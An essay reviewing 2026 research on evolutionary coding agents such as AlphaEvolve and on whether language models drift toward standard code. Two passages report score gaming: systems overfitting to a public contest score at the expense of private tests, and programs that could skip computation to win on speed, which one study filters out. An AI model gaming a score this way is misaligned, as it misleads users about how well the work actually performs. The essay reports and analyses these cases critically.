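In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was changing a constant. Edits that changed the program's structure were rarer, but had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Adding an external library appeared to help most, with 3.58 times the odds, but this was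 the one type on which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's.

They also tested how much of the progress on mathematical tasks could have come from changing constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and let a standard optimiser adjust the constants, with 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the same run, and 13 did at least as well. In one task, which was to place points so that no three form a small triangle, the run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning an intermediate program from that run gave 0.886.

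A program that sets a new record in mathematics may not be a new kind of program. AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the records changed very little, one from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The new value is verifiably better, but such a small gain could come from fine-tuning a known construction. The developers describe one of their results as a polished version of an earlier one.

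### Faster code for real machines

AlphaEvolve also improved programs that Google uses. The table shows the four cases that Novikov and colleagues describe. TPUs are Google's own chips for machine learning, and FlashAttention is a widely used routine for attention, the central operation in most language models.

| Task | Result | Check | Relation to existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose machines for jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources | Recent data not used in the search, then measurements in use | A short formula evolved from the one already in use |
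| Divide matrix multiplications into blocks on TPUs | 23% faster on average | Half the matrix sizes kept back; the arithmetic itself stays the same | Replaces a rule designed by experts |
| Simplify an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removes unnecessary bits | Confirmed by the chip's designers | Existing design tools found the same change independently |
| Speed up FlashAttention on graphics chips | 32% faster in one configuration | Random inputs, then experts for all possible inputs | Edits code that a compiler had generated |

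The data-centre formula is simple enough to read. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of both gets −3. One on which it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory gets −5.25. The formula thus avoids filling a machine's memory while much of its processor stands idle. The developers preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can understand and debug it. They don't show that it is an unusual formula, only that it works better than the old one.

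FlashAttention is better evidence of code that departs from the usual form. The models edited the intermediate code that a compiler produces before it generates instructions for the chip. This code is meant for debugging rather than editing, and the compiler had already optimised it heavily. The models still found changes that made it faster, and experts confirmed that the result was correct. However, the models could see all of the existing code, so they were modifying unusual code rather than inventing it. The circuit is weaker evidence because existing tools would have made the same simplification later in the design process.

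Large gains on one routine can also have a small effect overall. The faster matrix multiplication cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which implies that this routine had taken up roughly 5% of that time. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same process to programs that calculate with encrypted data, and returns only correct programs to the database. Otherwise, a program that skipped part of the calculation could be selected for its speed.

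Some gains disappear under stricter testing. The contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues used have a public score, which guides the search, and private tests, which decide the real result. When they ran the successive best programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve both raised their public scores, but on the private tests ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

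### Sameness in ordinary use

Most programmers ask a model for one answer, without any search. Two small studies from 2026 suggest that models then tend towards standard solutions.

In *DEPRO*, Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026) asked GPT-5 to correct 100 faulty programs without writing new solutions. People had submitted the programs for ten problems on the contest site Codeforces. GPT-5 needed 1.8 attempts on average, and the original programmers needed 3.68. Two competitive programmers rated how similar the model's approach was to the person's, from 1 to 5. When the approaches were similar, the solution was usually well known. GPT-5 tended to replace people's unconventional shortcuts and tricks, sometimes with longer or slower code. It also usually settled on one approach where several were valid.

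GPT-5 needed the most attempts, 4.2, on the problem with the lowest similarity, 1.9. Similarity and attempts are practically unrelated across the other nine problems, so this is only weak evidence that unusual code is harder for the model to correct. Parvez and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make standard solutions more likely.

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) compared what people write with and without a model. Each of 20 programmers solved two tasks with GitHub Copilot, which used GPT-4.1, and two similar tasks with no help, not even documentation. In each condition, one task required an algorithm and the other required the design of a small application.

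| | With Copilot | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct idea | 32 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Partly correct idea | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong idea | 7 | 11 |
| Code that ran | 35 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Unique ideas, algorithm tasks | 6 | 9 |
| Unique ideas, design tasks | 13 | 11 |

To measure diversity, they used a model that turns each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar numbers. They compared solutions to the same task, leaving out those based on a wrong idea. On the algorithm tasks, the average distance between solutions was 44.9% smaller for those written with Copilot than for those written without it. On the design tasks, it was 15.0% larger, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

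The smaller distance on algorithm tasks may partly reflect the form of the solutions. Seven of the solutions written without Copilot were pseudocode or plain descriptions, and others were unfinished, while nearly all those written with Copilot were complete programs. Saghi and colleagues chose their measure to compare these different forms, but it may still give a smaller distance between two complete programs than between a program and a description of the same algorithm. Only two of the four algorithm tasks had enough solutions both with and without Copilot for a direct comparison, though the distance fell on both.

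The number of unique ideas for algorithms was also lower, at six instead of nine, but this difference isn't significant, and the totals across both kinds of task were about the same. When many people ask the same model for an algorithm, it will often give them the same common one. In a design task, the programmer has more decisions to make, so the requests probably differ more. Programmers who came up with their own ideas and used Copilot to write or check the code also produced more diverse solutions. This fits the prediction view, because their ideas became part of the model's context.

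### What makes unusual correct code likely

AlphaEvolve combined many attempts with selection, which can produce programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a good program differs from the starting one by 15 changes, and the model proposes the next useful change 1% of the time. The chance of making all 15 changes in one attempt is 0.01¹⁵, or one in 10³⁰. If the system keeps each useful change when it appears, it needs only 15 × 100 = 1,500 attempts on average, and AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. This works only if each change raises the score by itself. If two changes help only together, the system must find both at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts.

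However, a high score can come from a short chain of improvements. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program was typically four steps from the starting program on contest problems and six on mathematical ones. They also cite a study by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary systems. The details of the process seem to matter less than having some way to generate and select programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

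To separate the effect of selection from that of context, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that always showed the model the starting program. It could still pick the best of many attempts, but the model couldn't build on earlier successes. With the same amount of computation, this version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. So did a version without background information about the problem. Using only a small model also lowered the scores on matrix multiplication. None of these versions replaced the language model with random edits, so we can't tell from this experiment how much selection would have achieved without a model's knowledge of code.

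Models also keep returning to familiar code if their context leaves out what has already failed. In the runs by Pelleriti and colleagues, about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same chain of programs, and this share rose over time in 118 of 121 runs. Some of these may be short lines that occur in many programs. But if the context doesn't include the fact that a line was tried and removed, the model can't use that fact to avoid proposing the line again.

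Pelleriti and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly with 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program. They gave each prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the same context broadly reproduces the improvement. The 76% figure doesn't establish this, because it compares total scores rather than improvements. If the previous program had scored 95 and the new best one 100, a program that scored 76 would be worse than both.

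Unusual code in the prompt isn't always enough to make a model write unusual code. GPT-5 often abandoned the unconventional tricks in programs it was asked to correct. The rest of the prompt may explain the difference from AlphaEvolve, which shows its model high-scoring programs and asks for improvements. Parvez and colleagues instead told GPT-5 that the program had given a wrong answer. A predictor that treats the failure as evidence against the whole approach would return to a standard solution, even if the trick was sound and the bug was elsewhere.

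All of this depends on a goal that a computer can check. Matrix multiplication is ideal because the equations and the number of multiplications specify exactly what the user wants without restricting the form of the solution. Few goals are this simple, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring until it led to valid solutions. Most of the mathematical problems in the original AlphaEvolve work came from two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them.

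Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, but they allow a language model to grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity. This extends the method to more of what users care about. But if the grading model rates familiar code as simpler, selection will favour typical code again.
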